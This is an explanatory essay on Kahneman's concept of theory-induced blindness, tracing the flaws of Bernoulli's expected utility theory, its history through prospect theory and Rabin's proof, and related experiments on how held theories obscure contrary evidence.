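# Theory-induced blindness: Kahneman on why accepted theories hide their own flaws

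## What Kahneman meant: Bernoulli's theory and its missing reference point

Theory-induced blindness is the difficulty of noticing flaws in a theory that one has accepted and uses to think. Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), the Israeli-American psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, introduced the term in chapter 25, "Bernoulli's Errors", of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *Kahneman in Quotes and Reflections* (Buttliere, Arvanitis and colleagues, 2024) reprints his definition. Once people have accepted a theory and used it as a tool in their thinking, "it is extraordinarily difficult to notice its flaws". If they then see something that seems not to fit the theory, they assume "that there must be a perfectly good explanation" which they have somehow missed.

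In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a theory of how people choose when the outcome is uncertain. Economists still build on it, although Kahneman thought two very short stories were enough to show that it misdescribes people. He wondered how so many able scholars could have used the theory for so long without raising that objection.

### Bernoulli's curve

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of $50. Many people would rather have $50 for certain, and some would settle for $45. This preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher expected value is called risk aversion. A theory in which people only compare expected values cannot explain it.

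Bernoulli's answer was that people weigh the utility of money, meaning how much an outcome is worth to them, and that utility does not rise in step with the amount. A thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. He made this exact by supposing that the utility of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Adding up many such small gains, from present wealth *a* to some later wealth *x*, yields a logarithm:

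*y* = *b* ln(*x*/*a*)

Here *y* is the utility gained or lost and *b* is a positive constant. The change in utility depends on the ratio between the two levels of wealth. Michael James on Money's *Bernoulli's Model of Risky Decisions* (2013) gives the example of someone with $200,000. For this person, winning another $200,000 is exactly as good as losing $100,000 is bad, because the first doubles their wealth and the second halves it. Similarly, winning $50,000 offsets losing $40,000.

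In the original form of expected utility theory, a person works out the utility of each possible outcome, averages these utilities by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average. The outcomes are total states of wealth. In an interview in Arthur's *The Irrational Model, or 'The Psychology of Stupidity'* (2002), Kahneman illustrated this with Bernoulli's merchant, who is considering sending a ship from Amsterdam to St. Petersburg in a season when 5 percent of ships sink. The merchant thinks about how much he will own in total if the ship arrives and how much if it sinks. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) described how the theory treats even a $20 bet on a coin toss this way, with a person with wealth *W* comparing staying at *W* with an even chance of moving to *W* + $20 or *W* − $20. They thought this was psychologically unrealistic because people facing small bets think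 of winning or losing $20.

It is easy to see why anyone would accept the theory, and Kahneman took care to show its appeal before attacking it. Chapter 25 has a table of utilities for different levels of wealth, from which these four entries come:

| Wealth (millions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 30 | 60 | 84 |

Each further million adds less utility. Going from 1 to 2 million adds 20 points, going from 2 to 4 adds 15 points per million, and going from 4 to 7 adds only 8 per million. A person choosing between 4 million for sure and an even chance of 1 million or 7 million has two options with the same expected value. But the sure thing has a utility of 60, while the gamble averages (10 + 84)/2 = 47, so the person takes the sure thing. Risk aversion, which had looked odd, follows from the plausible idea that extra money matters less to people who have more of it.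 The same reasoning explains why people buy insurance and why a richer party is willing to sell it to them. Because one curve explains all of this, the theory is useful, and people who have learned it will use it.

### Two counterexamples

In Kahneman's first story, Jack and Jill each have 5 million today. Yesterday Jack had 1 million and Jill had 9 million. Jack is obviously delighted and Jill miserable, but if utility depended on wealth alone, they would be equally happy. Kahneman added that Jack would be the happier of the two even if he had only 2 million today. Bernoulli's theory leaves out the reference point, the level from which a person feels an outcome as a gain or a loss. Here that level is what each of them had yesterday.

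A defender of Bernoulli could reply that Jack and Jill do have the same utility, in the sense of equal long-term financial means, and that their moods today are a different subject. Kahneman had drawn a similar distinction eight years earlier, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), where one investor learns that her wealth has dropped from 4 million to 3 million and another that hers has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. He asked who has more reason to be satisfied with her financial situation, and who is happier today. The first investor has more reason to be satisfied, but the second is happier. Bernoulli's analysis, he observed, deals only with the question about satisfaction. If that were the only problem, the dispute would be largely about the word "utility".

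The example of Anthony and Betty is harder to dismiss because it is about choice, which the theory is meant to explain. Anthony has 1 million and Betty has 4 million. Each can choose between owning 2 million for sure and an even chance of owning 1 million or 4 million. The sure option would double Anthony's wealth, while the gamble gives him an even chance of gaining nothing. Betty would lose half her wealth by taking the sure option, but if she gambles, she is equally likely to lose nothing or three quarters of it. Kahneman expected Anthony to take the 2 million and Betty to gamble.

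Kahneman invented both characters, but in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* he reported that a large majority of respondents prefer the gamble in problems like Betty's, such as a choice between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200.

With a logarithmic utility curve, Bernoulli's model does not predict Anthony's caution, although Kahneman remarked that the model can explain it and fails only with Betty. On that curve, moving from 1 to 2 million adds as much utility as moving from 2 to 4, so both Anthony and Betty should be indifferent between the gamble and the sure 2 million. In Kahneman's own table, the gamble has an expected utility of (10 + 60)/2 = 35, against 30 for the sure 2 million, so Anthony should gamble. The model predicts that he will be cautious only if the curve bends more sharply than a logarithm, as 100 − 100/*x* does, with *x* in millions.

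| Curve | 2 million for sure | Even chance of 1 or 4 million | Choice for Anthony | Choice for Betty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman's table | 30 | 35 | gamble | gamble |
| Logarithm, 100 ln *x* | 69.3 | 69.3 | indifferent | indifferent |
| Sharper bend, 100 − 100/*x* | 50 | 37.5 | sure thing | sure thing |

The slip does not damage the objection, which rests on the last two columns. They agree in every row, and they would agree for any other utility curve. If *U* is the utility of wealth, the theory compares *U*(2) with the average of *U*(1) and *U*(4), and neither depends on what the person has now. Any single curve therefore gives the same prediction for Anthony and Betty, so none can make Anthony cautious and Betty bold.

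Present wealth does appear in Bernoulli's formula, as *a*, but it doesn't affect the choice. With *a* = 1, Anthony values the sure thing at *b* ln 2 and the gamble at half of *b* ln 4, which is the same amount. With *a* = 4, Betty values both at −*b* ln 2. Changing *a* adds the same amount to the value of every option, so their ranking stays the same, just as measuring heights from the floor instead of from sea level doesn't change who is taller. In Kahneman's sense, a reference point must also make people respond differently to outcomes on either side of it. He and his colleague Amos Tversky built such a point into prospect theory, their 1979 replacement for Bernoulli's account.

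Two defences of Bernoulli remain. The first is that the theory allows different people to have different curves, so perhaps Betty is just bolder than Anthony. But if Anthony grew rich and would now gamble where he once played safe, no fixed curve would fit him. The theory assumes a fixed curve, which Kahneman called its assumption of fixed tastes in *A Psychological Perspective on Economics* (2003). The second defence is that the theory concerns rational choice, so if Anthony and Betty choose differently, the fault is theirs. Michael James on Money defends Bernoulli on such grounds, arguing that Kahneman misunderstood Bernoulli's claims. This may well save the theory as advice, but as a description of what people do, it still leaves out the obvious influence of their reference points.

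### How a flaw stays out of sight

An imaginary economist can illustrate Kahneman's explanation of why nobody pressed the point. She learns expected utility theory as a student and uses it for years to analyze insurance, investment and wages, so that by now she seldom examines the theory itself. When somebody tells her about Jack and Jill, she sees that the story fits the theory badly, but she assumes that she has missed a good explanation rather than that the theory is wrong. Her assumption is reasonable, because many people she respects accept the theory, and surely one of them would have noticed a flaw. To go further, she would have to hold on to her doubt and work out its consequences. Disbelieving is tiring, as Kahneman argued by drawing on the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, so she lets the matter drop.

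None of this requires her to be stupid or dishonest. When a student finds a case that seems to refute a well-tested theory, the most likely explanation is usually that the student has missed something. But if all the experts reason this way, each takes the others' silence as a sign that somebody has checked, when possibly nobody has.

Chapter 25 shows that Bernoulli's theory has a flaw, but Kahneman's explanation of why scholars failed to mention it is a plausible conjecture for which he gives very little evidence. He was certain that many scholars had thought of stories like these, noticed in passing that they conflicted with the theory, and not pursued the matter, but he didn't name any.

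Kahneman also wrote in the same chapter that a theory's errors seldom lie in what it openly asserts, but in what it ignores or takes for granted. These omissions are hard to dispute because there is no stated claim to challenge. In Bernoulli's formula, yesterday's wealth has no effect on today's satisfaction, but he never stated that assumption, and his readers discussed the formula rather than the assumption.

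Chapter 27 has the clearest illustration, a diagram in economics textbooks called an indifference map. One axis might show a person's income and the other the number of leisure days per year. Each curve joins combinations that the person likes equally well, so a point with less income and more leisure can lie on the same curve as one with more income and less leisure. The diagram doesn't mark the person's current income and leisure. Kahneman called this omission another case of theory-induced blindness. He found it surprising because everyone knows that both sides in wage negotiations argue about concessions from the existing contract.

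To show why the missing reference point matters, Kahneman imagined twins, Albert and Ben, with identical tastes and jobs. Their employer offers two improved positions, one with a raise and the other with extra paid leave. Both twins are indifferent between them, so they toss a coin to decide who gets which. Later the employer invites them to swap. According to the indifference map, they should still not care, since both positions lie on the same curve. Kahneman expected both to refuse, because one would feel the swap as a pay cut and the other as a loss of holidays, and people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

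Kahneman, a psychologist, recalled in *A Psychological Perspective on Economics* that these diagrams had long looked odd to him. It took him a long time to realise that this was because he kept looking for the person's current position, which the diagrams left out. Economists were used to the diagrams and did not find them odd. They had omitted the position because consumer theory treats it as irrelevant. But a researcher who believes that current holdings do not matter will not record them or vary them in an experiment, and so will not come across the evidence that they do.

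Kahneman later applied the same idea to his own field. Keren (2026), in *On the Goals and Limitations of Psychological Science*, reports an unpublished manuscript in which Kahneman observed that a paradigm makes some parts of the world easy to represent and may make others harder. His example was the practice, which he and Tversky had shared, of studying choices between gambles to learn about decisions in general. Fear, hope and regret fit less easily into that format than stated probabilities and tangible prizes do.

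### Three readings of the term

"Blindness" is a loose word for the two different failures in Kahneman's definition. The first is *overlooking*, in which a person does not see that an observation conflicts with the theory. The economist who reads an indifference map for twenty years without noticing that it omits the current position is overlooking a conflict. The second is *explaining away*, in which a person notices the conflict but assumes that some good explanation will save the theory. Strictly speaking, this is not blindness, because the person has seen the conflict. An example is the imaginary economist who hears about Jack and Jill, feels the difficulty and drops it.

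A third possibility, *keeping for want of better*, looks similar. People may know that a theory is flawed and still use it because no rival is more useful to them. Kahneman acknowledged this motive in the same 2003 article, granting that economists' standard assumptions "allow for tractable analysis". In *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, Starmer and Sugden (2025) use the term "best buy" for the model that best balances simplicity and fit to the data for a given purpose. Someone who agrees that Jack is happier than Jill but still prices insurance with Bernoulli's curve may have chosen it as a best buy.

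The difference matters because the long life of a theory is equally good evidence for all three, and because it affects which remedy will work. Pointing out the conflict should be enough for someone who overlooked it, but it will do little for someone who habitually explains conflicts away, and nothing for someone who already knew about the flaw and is waiting for a better theory.

Theory-induced blindness is also easy to confuse with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. The two overlap, since explaining away an awkward observation is one way of interpreting evidence in favour of a belief. In Buttliere and colleagues' collection, the contributor Ángela Jiang-Wang treats confirmation bias as a separate ingredient that, added to theory-induced blindness and overconfidence, makes people very stubborn. Confirmation bias can attach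 to any belief, such as a suspicion that one's neighbour is a thief, and it affects how people seek or interpret the evidence available to them. Theory-induced blindness requires a theory, because the theory determines which quantities people think to measure. An economist looking for evidence against Bernoulli might impartially vary the stakes, the odds and the subjects' total wealth. If she never thought to ask what they had owned the day before, she would still miss the flaw, even though she was free of confirmation bias.

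## From 1738 to today: who saw the flaw, and why the theory lasted

In chapter 26 of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that flaws in Bernoulli's model had gone unquestioned for more than two centuries. He wrote that one of them, the model's failure to explain why people turn down small bets, had escaped scholarly notice for more than 250 years. He counted from the date of Bernoulli's essay. But theory-induced blindness can only affect people who use the theory, so the count is fair only if scholars had accepted and used the theory all that time.

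### Centuries or decades

Bernoulli wrote in Latin for the academy in St. Petersburg, and the essay's early readers were mostly mathematicians. Moscati writes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that economists took up his theory only in the 1870s. Even then, some of them did not get the idea of utility from Bernoulli. Taylor (2024) points out in *Marginal Utility and New Saint Petersburg Paradoxes* that William Stanley Jevons, who helped to make utility central to English economics, had not read him.

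Historians disagree about how many economists then adopted the theory. Moscati reports that most economists accepted it between the 1870s and the 1910s, with some reservations. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, hardly anyone adopted it before 1944 apart from Alfred Marshall and Francis Edgeworth. The disagreement may be over whether economists who approved of the theory but did little with it count as having adopted it.

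In both accounts, the theory had few supporters by the early 1940s. In the 1920s and 1930s economists had come to think that people's choices reveal only how they rank things, not how much more they value one thing than another. If so, Bernoulli's method cannot work, because it averages utilities and so needs the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose a person ranks 4 million above 2 million and 2 million above 1 million. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for 1, 2 and 4 million fit this ranking, and so do 0, 2 and 3. On either scale, an even chance of 1 or 4 million has an average utility of 1.5. A sure 2 million has a utility of 1 on the first scale, so the gamble is better, but 2 on the second, so the sure amount is better.

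John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few consistency rules must choose as if maximizing expected utility. Their proof also gave a way to measure the gaps between utilities. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, by Moscati, gives an example. Suppose a person is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of $500 and a 60 percent chance of $1,000. If we set the utility of $500 at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $600 must be 0.6.

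This revival made Bernoulli famous among economists. In 1954, *Econometrica* printed the first English translation of his essay, *Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis*. The editor gave as the reason "the frequency with which Bernoulli's famous paper has been referred to" in recent discussion. Expected utility theory then dominated the economics of risk until at least the 1990s.

So economists accepted the theory for decades rather than centuries, and in two separate periods. The period that most needs explaining runs from 1944 to 1979, when Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory. Thirty-five years is much easier to explain than 250, but it is still a long time to accept a theory whose flaw two short stories can expose. An objection was already in print for most of those years.

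### Markowitz's objection

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on finance, proposed that utility depends on changes in wealth. He started from the fact that many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although both cost more than they pay out on average. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had explained this with a single curve for the utility of wealth that bends downward in some places and upward in others. Markowitz showed that such a curve has implausible consequences. For instance, it implies that people of middling wealth would welcome a fair coin toss that would leave them either rich or poor.

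His remedy was to measure outcomes from a person's customary wealth, so that the bends in the curve shift when that wealth changes. He also made the curve fall faster for losses than it rises for gains, because people generally avoid bets that give them an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount. Starmer and Sugden recount that he supported the proposal with a common observation, confirmed by an experiment, that gamblers take more risks after modest winnings than after modest losses. Markowitz's proposal included most of what Kahneman found missing from Bernoulli's theory, and it came out two years before the English translation of Bernoulli's essay. Frank Knight, the economist best known for *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), had already described people as valuing outcomes relative to a reference point.

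Few people followed Markowitz, partly because his theory still averaged utilities by their probabilities. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais showed that people give extra weight to certainty in ways that no such average can reproduce, and Markowitz's curve could not account for this. Kahneman and Tversky made this criticism of his theory in their 1979 paper. Moscati's more general explanation is that early experiments suggested expected utility theory predicted choices fairly well, so the difficult job of building psychology into it could wait. Economists who reasoned this way kept the theory because they had no better one.

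Kahneman's own account also does not fit well with the idea that the flaw was overlooked. He credited Markowitz, and he acknowledged that others had noticed before him that people seek risk when all their options are bad. Because the dominant theory had no plausible place for this fact, he wrote, it "had to be ignored". People can only ignore a fact they have seen, so this is closer to explaining the flaw away than to overlooking it. In 2011 he said that only a weakness of the scholarly mind could explain why the theory had survived. But in 2003, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, he had given a different explanation, that economists kept the utility of wealth because it suited their general assumption that people are rational. If so, they had a reason to keep the theory and need not have been blind to its flaw.

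Starmer and Sugden suspect that Kahneman classed Markowitz with the theorists who loosened the rules of rationality to preserve them. They think this was a mistake, since Markowitz offered his idea mainly as a hypothesis about how people behave. If they are right, Kahneman himself was too quick to dismiss a forerunner who had done much the same thing.

### Betting with pennies

The best evidence that people overlooked the flaw is Kahneman's story of how he and Tversky found it. In the early 1970s Tversky, the expert on decision theory, gave Kahneman a chapter about experiments that measured the utility of money. The participants won or lost a few pennies at a time. Kahneman, who had studied perception, wondered how anyone could learn about the utility of wealth by changing a person's wealth by less than a dollar.

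He didn't name the experiments, but one by the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee fits the description. Moscati describes how they tested ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen in early 1949. Each participant received a dollar per session and decided whether to bet on beating a given poker hand by rolling five dice. Losing cost 5 cents, and winning paid between 2.5 cents and $5.07. Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prizes at which a participant was indifferent between betting and not betting, and used them to calculate utilities. They assigned a utility of 0 to winning nothing and −1 to losing 5 cents.

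The zero point of this scale is the participant's position before the bet, so Mosteller and Nogee were in effect measuring the utility of gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky remarked in 1979 that most experimenters had implicitly treated utility this way. Mosteller and Nogee took their results as support for expected utility theory. The experimenters' own procedure included the reference point that the theory lacked, but few of them seem to have concluded that the theory needed one. Markowitz did, and he cited Mosteller and Nogee's experiment in support.

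Kahneman took his puzzle to Tversky the next day as a vague thought, expecting to be corrected. Tversky saw the point at once and remembered Markowitz's theory. Kahneman later attributed his own contribution to not knowing enough about utility theory "to be blinded by respect for it". In an interview that Starmer and Sugden quote, he said that Tversky had enormous respect for the theory, and that he himself "could see problems that he [Tversky] couldn't see".

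This is a single case that one of the two men recalled decades later, and it isn't purely one of overlooking, because Tversky already knew of a theory that included the missing part but hadn't used it. Still, it shows, as the published record cannot, that an expert able to recognize the flaw did not raise it until an outsider asked a naive question. Kahneman reported that the old idea soon seemed absurd to both of them. They were amused to find that they couldn't state their own wealth to within tens of thousands of dollars, so their wealth could hardly be guiding their choices about small bets.

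### The same choice, described twice

At first the two men studied only gains. Then Tversky casually suggested looking at losses, and they found that people who avoid risk when they stand to gain often seek it when they stand to lose. This gave them a direct test of Bernoulli's assumption. In their 1979 paper, one group imagined receiving 1,000 in addition to whatever they owned, and another imagined receiving 2,000. The sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family had about 3,000 a month to live on.

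| Received first | Gamble | Sure option | People asked | Chose the gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | even chance of winning 1,000 or nothing | win 500 | 70 | 16% | 84% |
| 2,000 | even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing | lose 500 | 68 | 69% | 31% |

In both rows, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer than before, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. A theory in which only final wealth matters therefore predicts the same choices in both groups, but 16 percent of one group gambled and 69 percent of the other. Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people had absorbed the first payment into their reference point and judged only what came after it. The money was imaginary, and a defender of the theory might object that people ignored the first payment, but that would be agreeing with Kahneman and Tversky. The experiment also improves on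 the story of Anthony and Betty, because a difference in taste between two invented characters can't explain the result.

### Rabin's proof

Kahneman's figure of 250 years refers to a different flaw, concerning small bets. Most people, he wrote, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. In Bernoulli's theory, the only possible reason is that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this explanation leads to absurd conclusions.

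To see why, divide a person's wealth into successive slices of $100. Let *a*(0) be the utility of the last slice she already owns, *a*(1) the utility of the next slice she might gain, and so on. Her utility curve is concave, which means that no slice is worth more to her than the one before it. If she refuses the bet at her present wealth, the two slices she could win are worth no more than the one she could lose:

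*a*(1) + *a*(2) ≤ *a*(0)

Now suppose that she would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth. Then for every *i*,

*a*(*i* + 1) + *a*(*i* + 2) ≤ *a*(*i*)

Since *a*(*i* + 2) is the smaller of the two terms on the left, it can be at most half of *a*(*i*). So the value of a slice at least halves with every further $200. The next $200 is worth at most *a*(0) to her, the $200 after that at most half as much, and the $200 after that at most a quarter. However much she wins, her gains add up to less than

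*a*(0) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*a*(0)

Losing $200 takes the last two slices she owns, which together are worth at least 2*a*(0). She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000, and she must still refuse if the prize is $20 million. Nobody behaves like this, so the curvature of utility cannot be why people refuse the small bet.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact sums. Rabin also showed that someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must refuse any even bet that risks $1,000, whatever the prize. The difficulty was partly known before 2000. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out by 1971 that a person with a smooth utility curve will always accept a small enough share of a favorable bet. Economists could have compared that result with people's ordinary reluctance to take small bets.

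Critics have disputed the premise that a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, which nobody can observe. But a much weaker premise is enough for the proof. Suppose she would refuse only until she was $2,000 richer, and that after that each further $200 was worth as much to her as concavity allows. Winning $20,000 would then raise her utility by at most about 2.2*a*(0), while losing $300 would lower it by at least 3*a*(0), so she would still have to refuse an even chance of one or the other. Kahneman thought it obvious that being a few thousand dollars richer or poorer doesn't change how people feel about such bets. That is an appeal to intuition, but denying it means claiming that people's caution about $100 would fade if their wealth changed by a few thousand dollars, which seems hard to believe.

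His statement that most people refuse the bet is less well supported. In the same chapter he wrote that many people need a possible gain of about $200 to offset a possible loss of $100, so they would be close to indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it. The proof applies only to people who refuse.

Another reply, from Ariel Rubinstein and later James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. Outcomes could equally be the income from a bet. This blocks the proof, because if outcomes are income, a person faces every bet from the same zero point. Her refusal then establishes only the first inequality and implies nothing about *a*(3), *a*(4) and the rest.

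The reply successfully defends the axioms, but it gives up Bernoulli's assumption. A utility curve for income that starts from zero at each new bet in effect has a reference point. It can account for the 1979 problems only if it bends one way for gains and the other way for losses, as the curve in prospect theory does. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) found that arguments like Rabin's also apply to a wide range of theories that drop expected utility. This suggests that the problem comes from treating outcomes as final wealth rather than from averaging utilities.

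Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, tested the income version by combining people's choices in a betting experiment in Paraguay with survey data on their incomes. She used a standard measure of how sharply utility bends, which equals 1 for Bernoulli's logarithm. If people had to spend their winnings immediately, their choices implied an average of about 1.9, which is plausible. If they could save some of the money, as people can, the figure was in the thousands. So the income version works only if people consider a bet separately from the rest of their finances. They probably do, but this is a fact about psychology that doesn't follow from the axioms.

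### The flaws of prospect theory

Kahneman then applied his term to prospect theory. He asked readers to imagine having a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, and then a 90 percent chance. Winning nothing is a non-event in the first case and a bitter disappointment in the second, because a person with a 90 percent chance has begun to count on the money. Prospect theory cannot represent this difference. It gives a value of zero to the reference point, which is usually what a person has now, so winning nothing has the same value in every gamble.

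Prospect theory cannot represent regret either. Suppose a person takes a 90 percent chance of $1 million and wins nothing. This hurts more if they turned down a sure $150,000 than if they turned down a sure $50. But in prospect theory, as in Bernoulli's, people value each option separately, so the option they turned down doesn't affect how they feel about the outcome. Kahneman thought these omissions were as obvious as the ones he had found in Bernoulli's theory, and that theory-induced blindness to them had helped prospect theory win acceptance.

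The record gives this diagnosis little support. Economists published theories of regret as early as 1982, three years after prospect theory, so the omission did not stay hidden for long. Kahneman wrote that these theories had less influence because they were more complicated and made few striking predictions that prospect theory did not, an explanation that does not involve blindness. Scientists treat theories as a bag of tools, he wrote, and will not carry a heavier bag "unless the new tools are very useful". This is a good description of why people keep a theory when they have no better one, and it could also explain why economists left Markowitz's theory alone.

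The later history of prospect theory includes a choice of this kind. Under the 1979 version, people could sometimes prefer a gamble that was plainly worse than another, unless they first noticed that it was worse and discarded it. Tversky and Kahneman removed this possibility in a tidier version in 1992. Starmer later found that people make some inconsistent choices that the 1979 version predicts and the 1992 version rules out. When Starmer and Sugden teased Kahneman about this in 1999, he seemed pleased and said of the 1992 change, "That was Amos".

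The evidence for loss aversion, the part of the theory that Kahneman valued most, has been less consistent than the evidence for the reference point. He gave the usual ratio as 1.5 to 2.5, meaning that a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 published estimates and found an average of just under 2. In the same year, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reanalyzed the raw choices from a smaller set of experiments and found a ratio of only 1.3. The gap may partly reflect differences in how researchers turn choices into a ratio.

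People also differ more than an average suggests. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered real bets to about 3,000 Americans in representative samples and found that around half weighed losses no more heavily than gains. Many accepted bets that would lose money on average. If this is right, Rabin's proof concerns a smaller share of the population than Kahneman supposed. The finding does little to defend Bernoulli's theory, though, because the 1979 pair of problems does not depend on loss aversion. People who weigh gains and losses equally can still choose the sure amount when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose, and no utility curve for total wealth is consistent with both choices when the final amounts are the same.

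## Experiments from 1951 to 2026: does holding a theory hide the evidence against it?

Kahneman offered an explanation for theory-induced blindness but no experiment. Psychologists had been running relevant experiments for decades, some with blurred photographs. A projector showed a picture far out of focus and gradually sharpened it until it was only slightly blurred, and viewers then said what they thought it was. Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986) summarized the findings of Wyatt and Campbell (1951) and of Bruner and Potter (1964) in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*. People who saw only the slightly blurred picture identified it about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for people who had first seen a blurrier version.

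Both pairs of researchers suggested that the viewers formed guesses from the early, poor image, and that these guesses kept them from making sense of the better one. If so, the viewers were overlooking evidence on the screen in front of them. The percentages alone don't prove that the guesses caused the difficulty, since staring at a blur might confuse people in other ways. A guess made a minute earlier is also very different from a theory that a profession has used for decades.

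Chess players are more like people who hold a theory, because they have spent years learning the ideas they use. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, showed strong players a position and asked for the quickest win. All the players soon spotted the smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence. The position also contained a less familiar win in three moves. In a second version, the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter win did.

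| Players | Found the short win, smothered mate available | Found the short win, smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

Candidate Masters are much stronger than average players, but with the familiar solution available they did no better than average players did without it. The researchers then tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Those who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares the smothered mate used.

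So a person can search sincerely and still look in the wrong place. But the smothered mate did work, only slowly. When the researchers gave it a real flaw by moving the bishop, every strong player noticed and gave it up. They then took 78 seconds to find the short win, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not seen the first version. The familiar idea had hidden a better alternative, whereas Kahneman's term is about a theory hiding its own flaws. The two may be connected, since people who keep a theory because they have no better one may have missed the better one because the theory drew their attention away from it.

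### The effort of disbelieving

Kahneman used Daniel Gilbert's work to explain how someone can notice a conflict with a theory and then stop pursuing it. In experiments that Gilbert and his colleagues published in 1990, participants read invented statements such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded and they had to press a button. These interruptions made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. Gilbert concluded that people at first believe whatever they understand and need further effort to reject it.

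Later experiments narrowed this conclusion. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found that interrupting people did not make them believe false statements when the statements were informative even if false. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people with relevant background knowledge rejected false statements quickly, even when distracted. Gilbert's participants knew nothing about monishnas, so they could not check what they were told. An economist who hears about Jack and Jill knows what disappointment is like, and the later results suggest she should easily reject the claim that the two are equally happy. She might still struggle if she checks the story against the theory rather than her own experience, but nobody in these experiments had a theory to protect. The experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that experts explain flaws away because doubt is tiring.

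### The sleeper effect

The most detailed case involving working scientists comes from Greenwald and colleagues, who were partly criticizing their own research. In 1943 the psychologist Carl Hovland and his team showed US Army recruits *The Battle of Britain*, a film meant to raise their confidence in their British allies. On some questions, opinions of the British had improved more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's team called this delayed persuasion a sleeper effect. According to the explanation that caught on, people discount a message when warned that its source is unreliable, but later stop connecting the warning with the message. Most social psychology textbooks published between 1955 and 1975 taught the effect.

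In 1971 Thomas Cook pointed out that nobody had properly demonstrated the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message gains influence over time. The experiments that the textbooks cited had found only that distrusted messages lost influence more slowly than trusted ones. For example, a trusted message might shift opinion by 6 points at first and 3 points later, while a distrusted one shifts it by 2 points at first and 1.5 points later.

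Greenwald and a colleague ran seven tests and found no gain. Four more tests in 1977, using a new computerized method, also found none. In 1978 Cook's group found a sleeper effect and replicated it. Cook's group had given the warning after the message, while most earlier researchers had given it before. In 16 experiments between 1977 and 1984, Greenwald's group tried several changes of procedure, and only the timing of the warning mattered. They then repeated the 1978 experiment, testing the warning both before and after the message, and the effect appeared only when the warning came after.

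They explained that a late warning has a separate influence, which fades faster than the message's. If the message raises opinion by 10 points and the warning lowers it by 8, the net effect is 2. If these later shrink to 6 and 1, the net effect grows to 5, even though both influences have weakened. A warning that comes first weakens the message from the start, so the net effect doesn't grow later. Two other psychologists had used a similar principle in 1959, so this explanation could have come about 25 years sooner.

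Greenwald's group attributed the delay to a fixation on the forgotten-warning explanation, and admitted that they had shared this fixation until 1982. They had asked whether the sleeper effect existed, and had treated the answer as showing whether that one theory was right. Yet they had no great faith in the theory, and remarked that readers might suspect them of wanting it to fail. This case of overlooking suggests that a theory can limit what researchers think of varying even if they doubt it.

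They also described a habit that is closer to explaining away. A researcher whose prediction fails can report the failure, or assume the procedure was at fault, change it and try again. If she keeps changing it until the prediction comes true, the result may depend on one of her changes, but she will probably report it as support for the theory in general. Many researchers had admitted to such practices in a 1975 survey by Greenwald. The history of sleeper effect research is weaker evidence, because it is a single case that researchers who took part in it reconstructed afterwards, and nobody knows how quickly researchers without a theory would have solved the puzzle.

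Greenwald's group proposed that researchers ask under what conditions a result appears, instead of whether a theory is true. Critics replied that research without theory would produce disconnected findings, each true only in narrow circumstances. The group had anticipated this objection with the example of a finding that people who say something they don't believe come to believe it more if they are paid a small reward than a large one. Over thirteen years, researchers found four conditions for this effect, including that people must speak freely and be able to foresee that their statement will do harm. Researchers then replaced the list with a single idea, that people change their belief when saying something false conflicts with their image of themselves. Finding exceptions can therefore lead to a better theory, but the example also shows that somebody has to be looking for a better theory.

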